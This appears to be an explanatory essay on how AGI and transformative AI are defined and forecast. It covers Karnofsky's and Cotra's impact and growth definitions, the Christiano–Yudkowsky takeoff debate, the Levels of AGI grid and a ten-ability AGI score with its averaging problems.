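# AGI timelines and the difference between useful, general and transformative AI

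## Useful, general and transformative: three separate tests

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This standard comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written to explain the Open Philanthropy Project's funding priorities. Forecasters put dates on both and often talk as though the two will arrive together, which is possible but not required by the definitions.

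The events of late 2026 are hard to reconcile with treating useful, general and transformative AI as a single milestone. AI systems have settled famous open problems in mathematics, and the leading AI companies take in tens of billions of dollars a year. Yet economic growth looks fairly ordinary. American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), compared with the average of 3.1% since 1947 given in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Experts also disagree about whether AGI already exists. OpenAI suggested in September that it may have arrived or be close. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential abilities.

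Much of the puzzle goes away once we separate three things that "advanced AI" can mean. An AI system is useful if people and firms pay for it because it helps with their work. It is general to the extent that it can handle many different kinds of task. It is transformative if it changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. We can judge a system's usefulness by looking at its buyers and its generality by looking at the system itself, but we can tell whether it is transformative only from its effects on everybody else, which may come much later.

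Generality, meaning how many things a system can do, is also separate from skill, meaning how well it does them. Musser contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and its successors play far better than any human. Professional players rely on these chess engines to prepare for matches, so the engines are useful AI in one small trade, but they cannot play draughts or read a contract. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) explain in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that researchers at Google DeepMind call this combination of great skill and no breadth "Virtuoso Narrow AI". "Virtuoso" is the level at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on the researchers' scale of ability. The category includes AlphaGo,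 the program that beat the best human Go players.

An early language model is close to the reverse. Anyone could ask it for a poem, a sum or a translation and get an attempt, usually a poor one. Few employers would have paid for the results, and the model had little effect on the wider world. But it could attempt an open-ended range of requests, which is what "general" means to Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed. On this view, the model passed the test of generality before it passed the test of usefulness.

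The third case is a system that does only science. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, changed how structural biologists work. Yet protein structure prediction is one of the standard examples of narrow AI in IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, because a system trained for it cannot apply what it has learned to other tasks. Changing one field is also far short of an industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) has a separate category, "narrowly transformative", for AI that could irreversibly change a single domain, much as nuclear weapons changed warfare but, unlike electricity, did not become a general-purpose tool of the economy.

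A narrow system could even be transformative without being AGI. Karnofsky imagines AI that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, while lacking many abilities that people have. Whether anyone will build such a system is an open question, but the possibility is reason enough to distinguish the two terms.

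### Where the term AGI came from

The term "artificial general intelligence" caught on because it contrasts wide ability with narrow ability, but its first known use was in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a conference paper about arms races. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could replace people in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations. They need not be conscious or work like a brain. Gubrud worried about a war machine that could run itself, without tired or reluctant people. This earliest definition already combined wide ability with use in real work, and the paper's main subject was the upheaval in world affairs that would follow.

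The term caught on after it was coined a second time, independently. In the early 2000s Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities and needed a title. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends for something better and getting "Artificial General Intelligence" from Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind. Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates it to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's work.

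The editors had considered the term "strong AI" but disliked it. Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed insulting to the people who built existing systems. Goertzel points out that Deep Blue, for example, is a strong chess player. Philosophers were also already using "strong AI" for a claim about whether programs have minds.

The editors wanted a name for a different research goal. Most of the field at the time was building programs for one specialised area, such as chess or medical diagnosis, which Pennachin and Goertzel call "narrow AI" in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. They grant that some of these programs were extremely successful, but argue that solving such problems one at a time contributes less than people think towards a system that can move between domains, because the best way to build one piece of a mind in isolation may be a bad way to build it as part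 of a whole. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly describes the term as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI then, took the term as a put-down of colleagues with limited aims, some of whose work on games later helped advance the whole field.

The pioneers did not have human-level AI in mind as the contrast, and Goertzel thought it a bad target. He objected that it "sets the goal too low", since humans are not especially intelligent among all possible minds, and that nobody could say what "human level" means for a mind quite unlike ours (Goertzel, 2007). Pennachin and Goertzel add that human intelligence is "not all that general". People are quick at vision and social life, which evolution prepared them for, but slow and clumsy at abstract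 probability. Goertzel accepts that no real system will ever be completely general. He treats generality as a matter of degree, distinct from the degree of intelligence.

Early definitions of AGI also compared machines with humans. Gubrud measured machines against the human brain, and Pennachin and Goertzel wanted a system that could solve problems across domains "in the same sense that a human can". But the comparison served mainly to show what breadth looks like, and the idea that AGI must match or beat people at nearly everything became dominant later. Someone who holds to the older contrast with narrow AI and someone who holds to the newer standard can agree about everything a chatbot does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

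### Uneven ability

AI improves unevenly, which complicates "human level" as a standard. Its capability is jagged, meaning that it performs far above the human level on some tasks and below it on others. The image goes back to a field experiment with management consultants, in which the experimenters described a "jagged technological frontier". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) relates that AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

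There may be no single date when AI reaches human level. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, expects AI to be vastly superhuman at some important tasks before it is at least human-level at all of them. Even if two forecasters have identical views about the technology, one who defines human-level AI by its weakest ability will name a much later date than one who defines it by its average ability.

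Jaggedness affects usefulness too. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively, because users cannot tell in advance where it will fail. An accountant who has to check every line may save little time with a system that gets nineteen out of twenty right.

### What a system can do and what people use it for

A system's abilities limit what people could do with it but don't determine what they will do. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, can take a long time. For example, a law firm may have access to a model that drafts sound contracts and still pay junior lawyers to draft them.

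This is why a test score is a poor guide to economic effects. Burnell and colleagues propose an elaborate set of cognitive tests for measuring progress towards AGI, but state explicitly that these cannot replace trials of a system on the work it is meant to do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that a general technology changes society as a whole only if it also keeps improving, spreads throughout the economy and leads to further inventions that make it more valuable.

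If AI can improve faster than people adopt it, it can keep changing the world after it stops improving. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that the AI of their time might irreversibly alter policing and privacy through wider use in surveillance, even without further technical advances. A forecast of what AI will change therefore needs a view about adoption as well as abilities, but many published dates leave adoption out.

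### Timelines and median dates

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Careful forecasters spread their probability over many years. In May 2016, Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, by 2036. One can act on that forecast, but it leaves open whether the most likely decade was the 2040s or some time in the next century.

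The median date is the year by which a forecaster gives even odds that AI will have reached the milestone. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg gives a 50% chance that an artificial agent will be able to handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform by 2028, which makes 2028 his median date for "minimal AGI". He expects "full AGI", which covers the entire range of human cognition, including feats like new scientific theories, to take a further three to six years. A headline writer could report either date as Legg's forecast for AGI.

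People also use "median" for the middle answer in a group. Karnofsky cites a 2014 survey in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked researchers for the year by which they saw a 10% chance of AI that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. A gap like this appears when some respondents name very distant years, which raises the mean but barely changes the median. This is a good reason to report medians, but a median doesn't show how uncertain a forecaster is. If one forecaster is nearly certain that a milestone will fall between 2032 and 2038, and another spreads the probability from next year to the end of the century, both could have a median date of 2035 but good reason to make quite different plans.

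### Growth rates and doubling times

Gross domestic product (GDP), a country's output of goods and services, is the first place to look for signs that AI has transformed the economy. Growth figures normally refer to real GDP, which is adjusted for inflation. Quarterly US figures are given as annual rates, so 4.3% growth means that output rose by about 1.1% in three months, a pace that would add up to 4.3% over a year.

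Quarterly growth figures vary widely and can change when revised. The government's first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4%, as Wiseman (2026) reported in October in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*. A month later, the estimate was 4.3%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows quarterly growth since the start of 2025 ranging from 0.1% to 4.3%. A single quarter, whether strong or bad, is therefore weak evidence about whether AI has changed the economy's pace.

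GDP also captures some effects of AI much better than others. According to Wiseman, business investment in information-processing equipment rose at a 37.4% annual rate in the third quarter, but Econbrowser notes that much of the AI spending went on imported goods, so its net contribution was more modest. When an American firm buys a chip made abroad, investment and imports rise by the same amount, and the two cancel out in GDP. A mathematical proof that a model finds adds to GDP only what somebody pays for it, whatever it may eventually be worth.

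Growth over longer periods is easier to think about in doubling times. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 3% a year, that is 0.693 divided by 0.0296, or about 23 years. At low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same answer.

| Growth per year | Years for output to double |
|---|---|
| 2% | 35 |
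| 3% | 23 |
| 4.3% | 16 |
| 10% | 7 |
| 30% | 2.6 |

A single quarter of 4.3% annualised growth is unremarkable, but an economy that kept up that rate would double in 16 years instead of 23. Some people go further and define AGI itself by economic growth. METR's *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*, a short guide from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, mentions a threshold of 10% a year for the whole world. At that rate, the world economy would quadruple within fifteen years.

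## Defining advanced AI by its effect on the world

A funder choosing which problems to work on cares much more about how many people a development will affect, and how deeply, than about whether a machine thinks like a person. The term "transformative AI" came about roughly this way. Karnofsky started by asking what the most significant developments in history were, and whether anything in a given cause could compare with them. The answer is usually no, but Karnofsky thought it might be yes for AI. He thought of the agricultural and industrial revolutions because both permanently changed the nature of civilisation.

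Defining AI by its effects also avoids some old arguments. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, said that people who hear about powerful AI tend to ask what happens if it has no feelings or can't love. They also argue about whether it will be a single program or many systems spread through industry. People can worry about upheaval without settling these questions, because a machine without feelings could still cause a lot of it.

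Funders also have to plan around the date of the upheaval. Cotra told Filan that if Open Philanthropy had expected transformative AI only in 40 to 80 years, it would have leaned towards slow projects, such as working with high-school students, and would have had less to ask of today's machine-learning researchers. A forecast of when AI will match people on some set of tests helps a funder choose between projects only if the funder also knows how that AI would affect the world.

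### Karnofsky's two definitions

The short definition, a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, leaves a lot to judgement. Karnofsky therefore added a longer one, under which AI is transformative if it meets any of these conditions:

- It could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of a transition on that scale.
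- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of the world's wages.
- It is itself the technology that drives the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The condition about jobs concerns only what an AI system is able to do, so a system could meet it in a laboratory before anyone had lost a job. Karnofsky included it because he expected that such a system would probably transform the economy, and that a system with such broad abilities would far surpass people in at least some fields. The condition refers to the jobs of 2016, so it stays fixed as the job market changes. If AI took over all that work and people moved into new occupations, it would have met the condition even with everyone employed.

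The condition about science concerns both the AI's abilities and its effects. The AI must be able to do the research alone, although Karnofsky notes that human scientists might still work with it to make faster progress. The resulting technology must also change the world, and historians might take decades to agree that it did. Only the condition about surveillance and weapons is entirely about effects.

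The longer definition is therefore less purely about impact than the shorter one, and Karnofsky acknowledges that neither strictly implies the other. If a company built AI that could do most of the jobs of 2016 and governments then banned it, the AI would meet the longer definition but not the shorter one.

Karnofsky left AGI out of both because it seemed too restrictive. The essay used Wikipedia's definition of AGI at the time, a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. Such a machine would very likely be transformative, but one that outperformed people in only a few important fields might be too. For example, AI might greatly reduce the labour of interpreting surveillance data, with large effects on who holds power. The benefits and risks of such a system could be quite different from those of AGI and still deserve a funder's attention.

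The broader term also affected the forecast. Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036 partly because there seemed to be many routes to it, some of which didn't require copying most of what the human brain does. Because the 10% covers all of these routes, someone could accept it and still think AGI by 2036 was much less likely.

### How big the industrial revolution was

Readers tended to underestimate how large a change the definition requires. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, complained that most people who came across the short definition misunderstood it, perhaps because they had heard so much about a "fourth industrial revolution". People who use that phrase usually mean a much smaller change, about as big as the spread of electricity or the arrival of computers, which they also count as industrial revolutions.

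To show the difference, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history: life expectancy, income per person, extreme poverty, energy use, military capacity and the share of people living in democracies. All six come from Muehlhauser's longer personal project, *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* Each line is nearly flat for almost three thousand years and then shoots up. The Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars are small disturbances by comparison.

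Average life expectancy, for instance, probably stayed between 25 and 30 years until industrialisation. Muehlhauser estimates that it then rose by about 36 years by 2000, more than seven times the width of its earlier range. World output per person, in 1990 dollars, stayed between $90 and $200 from ancient times to 1800 and had reached $6,539 by 2000. On this scale, even a universal cure for cancer would fall well short of transformative.

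Muehlhauser found no long-run figures for happiness or the quality of social lives, and the estimates of energy use and military capacity cover only the leading societies of the West and the East. Military capacity also stands in for technology as a whole, on the reasoning that a society able to fly bombs around the world can fly passengers too. Muehlhauser assumes for convenience that the industrial revolution caused the rise, but calls that assumption "quite plausibly wrong". The rise still looks large despite these limits, but they weaken the case for attributing it to one event.

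A bigger difficulty is that most of the rise came late. Britain's industrial revolution is usually dated from about 1760 to 1830, but world output per person was only 300 in 1850 and 679 in 1900, and then grew almost tenfold in the twentieth century. So "comparable to the industrial revolution" could refer to the seventy years in which Britain mechanised, or to the two centuries of growth that followed. Muehlhauser clearly means the two centuries of growth. If the phrase meant only the seventy years, one could argue that computers have already met the standard.

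### Narrowly, ordinarily and radically transformative

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found that people were using "transformative" very loosely. In 2018 the White House announced that AI was already transforming American life. The political scientist Allan Dafoe used the term for AI that could bring "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", while Michael Horowitz, who studies military technology, used it for AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. Horowitz's definition describes the system rather than its effects, so a fairly modest chatbot might qualify.

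Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone propose grading the changes instead. At every level, the change has to be practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Electricity qualifies because removing it now would disrupt hospitals and trade so badly that a great many people would die. The levels differ in how much of life the change affects and how extreme it is.

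| Level | What changes irreversibly | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One field or sector, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | The course of human progress and well-being as a whole | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

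The middle level has the same name as Karnofsky's concept but sets a much lower bar. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count electricity as transformative, whereas Karnofsky's standard corresponds to their "radically transformative" level. Readers of a forecast for transformative AI should therefore check whether something as important as electricity would meet its definition. If it would, the date ought to be earlier, perhaps by decades.

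Many researchers think that AI on the scale of the industrial revolution is centuries away or impossible. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone include a milder level in the hope that these researchers will still discuss AI on the scale of electricity. But a different word for this level would have been better. Convergence Analysis, an AI research organisation, summarises the work of the researcher Ben Garfinkel in a survey of definitions. Garfinkel calls widely used inventions that lead to many others "general purpose technologies", and reserves "revolutionary" for the few that fundamentally change how economies produce things, such as domesticated crops and the steam engine. Convergence Analysis nonetheless settles on "transformative" for AI that causes significant, irreversible changes throughout society. It takes the agricultural and industrial revolutions as loose benchmarks, but electricity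 seems to fit this definition too.

### Growth as the measure

Cotra replaced the historical comparison with a number. Cotra told Filan that transformative AI makes the economy grow ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Annual growth rises from about 3% to about 30%. Over 18 years, an economy growing 3% a year becomes 1.7 times as large, while one growing 30% a year becomes about 112 times as large. Whether such growth could happen is a separate dispute.

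*Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) counts software as transformative if it would accelerate world growth tenfold, assuming people used it everywhere it was profitable. Suppose a model could profitably do most office work, but firms took ten years to reorganise around it. World growth might stay near 3% for much of that time, and the model would still qualify.

This makes sense if the aim is to date the technology's arrival and forecast the speed of adoption separately. But growth statistics alone can't show whether the milestone has been reached. Somebody has to estimate how fast the economy would have grown if firms had adopted the software wherever it was profitable, and people who disagree about AI will also disagree about that estimate.

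A growth threshold also misses some changes that Karnofsky wanted to include. A government might use AI surveillance to make itself impossible to remove, and so change the course of history, while its economy grew by only 1% a year. Karnofsky's condition about surveillance and weapons covers this case. Cotra acknowledges in a footnote to her report that AI could be transformative without affecting GDP in the expected way.

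The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano instead uses growth to define how sudden the change would be, which people who study it call the speed of "takeoff". In 2018 he proposed that takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* later applied the same test to past growth.

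Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, because 1.19 to the fourth power is roughly 2. That is about six times the present pace, so "slow" is a relative term. Cotra's threshold lies between Christiano's two doublings:

| World growth per year | Years to double | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 | Roughly the present pace |
| 19% | 4 | Christiano's four-year doubling |
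| 30% | 2.6 | Cotra's tenfold acceleration |
| 100% | 1 | Christiano's one-year doubling |

Christiano expects takeoff to be slow because people usually build a worse version of a technology before a better one. Very powerful AI should therefore come before incredibly powerful AI, and its effects should be nearly as large. If so, the most powerful systems will arrive in a world that AI has already greatly disrupted. Economic growth of 19% a year would then be an unmistakable warning that they were coming.

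### Whether growth would give any warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless researchers first learn to control it, rejected this picture in a debate with Christiano about the test (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He mainly expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until the world ended within seconds. He argued that a system with 95% of the necessary technology need not have even 10% of the effect. The first nuclear reactor was nearly critical an hour before it became critical, but it was still of little use to anyone. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes weren't simply slower versions of the Flyer.

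Yudkowsky also thought that institutions would hold back growth. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly get it to patients any sooner. On this view, world output stays close to its trend until some AI is capable enough to get around the bureaucracy altogether, and by then it is too late for a warning.

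These examples show that a near miss can be worth very little when a technology has a threshold, but they don't establish that AI has one. Companies already earn tens of billions of dollars from systems with obvious gaps, which is some evidence for Christiano's view that partial versions are valuable. That revenue is still far smaller than the output that world growth of 19% would add.

The historical evidence is also inconclusive. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled within some period without first having doubled within a period four times as long. It found only two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, probably without having doubled within 24,000 years before that, though records from that far back are sparse.

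The industrial revolution is not on the list, which fits Christiano's expectation of a gradual acceleration. But the older of the two cases coincides with the beginning of agriculture, one of the two events used to define transformative AI, so it would be rash to treat a sudden transition as unprecedented.

Economic growth could also look abrupt even if AI progress is gradual. The online post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. Because the AI part starts small, it can grow very quickly for years before it adds much to the total.

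A commenter on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* replied with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI and people produce the same amount. If each produces 1 unit, AI produces 3 units a year later, and the total rises from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI produced 1/81 of a unit, so the total was about 1. With a little growth in human output as well, the economy doubled over those four years, so takeoff counts as slow.

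The four-year doubling gives no advance warning in this case, though, because it ends just as the one-year doubling begins. If human output stays constant, total output grows by about 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% in the four successive years, so an economist watching annual growth might have two years' warning.

The result also depends on how fast AI output grows. If it rises tenfold each year and human output stays at 1, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces an eighth as much as people do, and total output goes from 1.125 to 2.25. In the four years before that, AI added only about 12% to output, so takeoff counts as fast even though AI's growth rate never changed. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objects to using GDP for AI timelines at all, partly because the point of no return could come before growth speeds up.

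Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone similarly suggest that a new kind of AI might produce radical change without first passing through the milder levels they define. Steam power began with a few uses and eventually transformed society as a whole, whereas nuclear weapons transformed only warfare. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think the possibility of skipping levels has been neglected, and they recommend preparing for both gradual and sudden change, since people would have far less time to react if the milder stages never came.

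### Dating a transformation

A transformation may be impossible to recognise even after it has begun. Muehlhauser explains in a footnote that the effects of AI need not have appeared by the forecast date. It is enough for developments in AI to have made them more or less inevitable, as the full effects of the industrial revolution may have been by 1810. But nobody in 1810 could have known that. If world output per person was about 200 in 1800 and 300 in 1850, it grew by less than 1% a year. An observer could see the mills and steam engines, but would have needed much longer to see that the growth would continue.

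This affects how to judge the forecast for 2036, which Muehlhauser restates as at least a 10% chance that transformative AI "will be developed" by then. Ordinary growth in 2036 wouldn't show that it hadn't been developed, because the economic effects might come later. Fast growth would be good evidence that it had been, but slow growth would be much weaker evidence that it hadn't.

Convergence Analysis points out that the development of transformative AI, its deployment and its transformation of society may each happen at a different time. It adds that the gaps could be short, since ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. That is weak evidence, because trying a chatbot takes much less effort than reorganising a company around one.

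Forecasters who want a date they can calculate have therefore gone back to describing what the AI can do. Cotra admitted to Filan that the impact definition lacks concreteness, and instead estimated when developers could afford the computing power to train a "transformative model". This is a single model that would produce the required acceleration if people ran copies of it everywhere. To gauge how large it would need to be, Cotra imagined a virtual worker who could do whatever a person can do remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. Cotra thought this would be sufficient, though perhaps more than necessary. Transformative AI could arrive earlier than estimated if several specialised models together had the same effect, or later if developers ran short of suitable training data.

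Karnofsky moved in the same direction in 2021. *Forecasting transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, still defines the term loosely, by a "new, qualitatively different future", but focuses on AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. A later Open Philanthropy report considers AI that could "readily" perform nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. People could check for abilities like these before the economy had changed. Predicting when AI will have them is separate from predicting whether they would be enough to bring about another industrial revolution.

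## Defining AGI by the range of human abilities it matches

The main attraction of defining AGI by ability is that a developer can test a model's abilities before anyone has bought it, without waiting for firms to reorganise or economic growth to change. The result also doesn't depend on markets or regulation. If a government banned AI from practising medicine, a model that could diagnose patients as well as a good doctor would still have that ability.

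In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) hold as a principle that a definition of AGI should concern a system's potential, not its deployment. They also hold that an AGI need not be conscious or think the way people do, because we care about what it can do. They don't require it to have a body, though they say physical skills would make it more general. Testing for AGI still requires choosing the tasks and the people to compare the machine with, and most of the disagreement is about those choices.

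### From achieving goals to a grid of levels

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which Todd quotes in *Do we already have AGI?* An environment is anything the agent can act in and get feedback from, such as a maze, a card game or a stock market. A chess program does badly on this definition because chess is only one of many environments.

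Legg and Hutter's mathematical version adds up an agent's expected success in every environment that a computer could simulate. Simpler environments count for more, with the weight halving for each extra bit in the shortest program that simulates the environment. Nobody can calculate the total exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method for finding the shortest program. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe later proposed a more practical test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes it as measuring how well an agent adapts across automatically generated environments.

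Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't refer to humans, so it sets no threshold at which an agent becomes "general". Todd thinks any such threshold is ultimately arbitrary, but that the human level is a natural place to put it.

Morris and colleagues, including Legg, classify AI systems on a grid by generality and performance. Generality is either narrow or general. Performance is mostly given as a percentile, so a system at the 90th percentile does a task better than 90% of the comparison group.

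| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
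| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, and it may do better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right. The chatbots therefore counted as Emerging AGI overall.

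The placements in the table are also from 2023. Todd cites the paper's 2025 update as still putting AI at the Emerging level. That update renamed Level 4, previously "Virtuoso", but kept the assessment dated September 2023, so the placement is not evidence about the models of 2025 or late 2026.

The grid is more useful for comparing definitions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that chatbots already were AGI, and Morris and colleagues place that definition at Level 1. Legg's older definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, fits Level 2. OpenAI's definition, based on paid work, is closer to Level 4. Forecasters who give dates for "AGI" could therefore mean different levels.

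However, Morris and colleagues didn't propose a benchmark. They don't list the tasks or say how many a system must pass, though they guess the share will be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object to only two degrees of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they propose five, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

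### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) sets out a more concrete checklist. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the field's claims. The paper defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental skills and its level in each.

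They turn this into tasks by borrowing the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many different tests and using factor analysis to find groups of tests on which scores rise and fall together. Each group suggests an underlying ability. Most major intelligence tests that clinicians use today follow the theory at least loosely.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten abilities and gave each of them 10 points, so a score of 100% means AGI.

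| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
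| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Think of many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

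Each ability's points are divided among narrower skills. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, working out a hidden rule from examples is worth 4 points, deduction and understanding other people's beliefs are worth 2 each, and planning and adapting to feedback are worth 1 each. GPT-5 lost 2 points on working out hidden rules and 1 on adapting to feedback.

Graders use whatever tests are best at the time, rather than a fixed set of questions, to decide whether a system can do each kind of task. They can reword questions in case a company has trained its model on the originals. This should make the definition last longer than an ordinary benchmark, but it also means two graders could reasonably give the same model different scores.

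In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would get full marks on everything. The often-quoted 57% is the score of GPT-5, a 2025 model, so it gives little indication of how far today's models are from 100%.

The 30-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is also a poor basis for extrapolation, because gaining another ten points could take six months or many years, depending on which abilities are missing. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, which uses the same definition, distinguishes gaps that ordinary engineering could close from those that need a breakthrough, or even a change as large as the one that produced today's language models.

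### How an average can hide a zero

Suppose system A gets full marks on nine abilities and zero on long-term memory storage, while system B gets 90% on all ten. Both have an AGI score of 90%, but A is like a brilliant colleague who forgets the client, the project and the day's corrections every night, while B is only a little weak at everything. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

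Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the average instead. If the ten scores are s₁ to s₁₀, the generalised mean is

M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p penalise uneven scores more. With p = ½, we average the square roots of the scores and square the result. System A's square roots are nine 10s and one 0, which average 9, so its score falls to 81%. System B stays at 90%. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the scores. A single zero makes the product zero, so A gets 0% and B still gets 90%.

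Fourati combines the results for all values of p between −1 and 1 into one figure. GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%, compared with ordinary averages of 58% and 27%. (The 58% comes from an earlier version of GPT-5's scores.)

The 24% depends on some fairly arbitrary choices, though. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to stop the formula breaking down. Without that change, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 0% instead of 16%. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning benchmark, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support for the 24% figure, because two tests with different questions needn't give the same percentage.

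A deeper problem is Fourati's premise that a near-zero score in any of the ten abilities rules out general intelligence. A person deaf from birth would lose most of the points for auditory processing, and a strict average would pull their total down sharply, but nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. A zero for storing new memories seems much more damaging, but a formula that treats all ten abilities alike can't reflect that difference.

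### Measuring how fast a system learns

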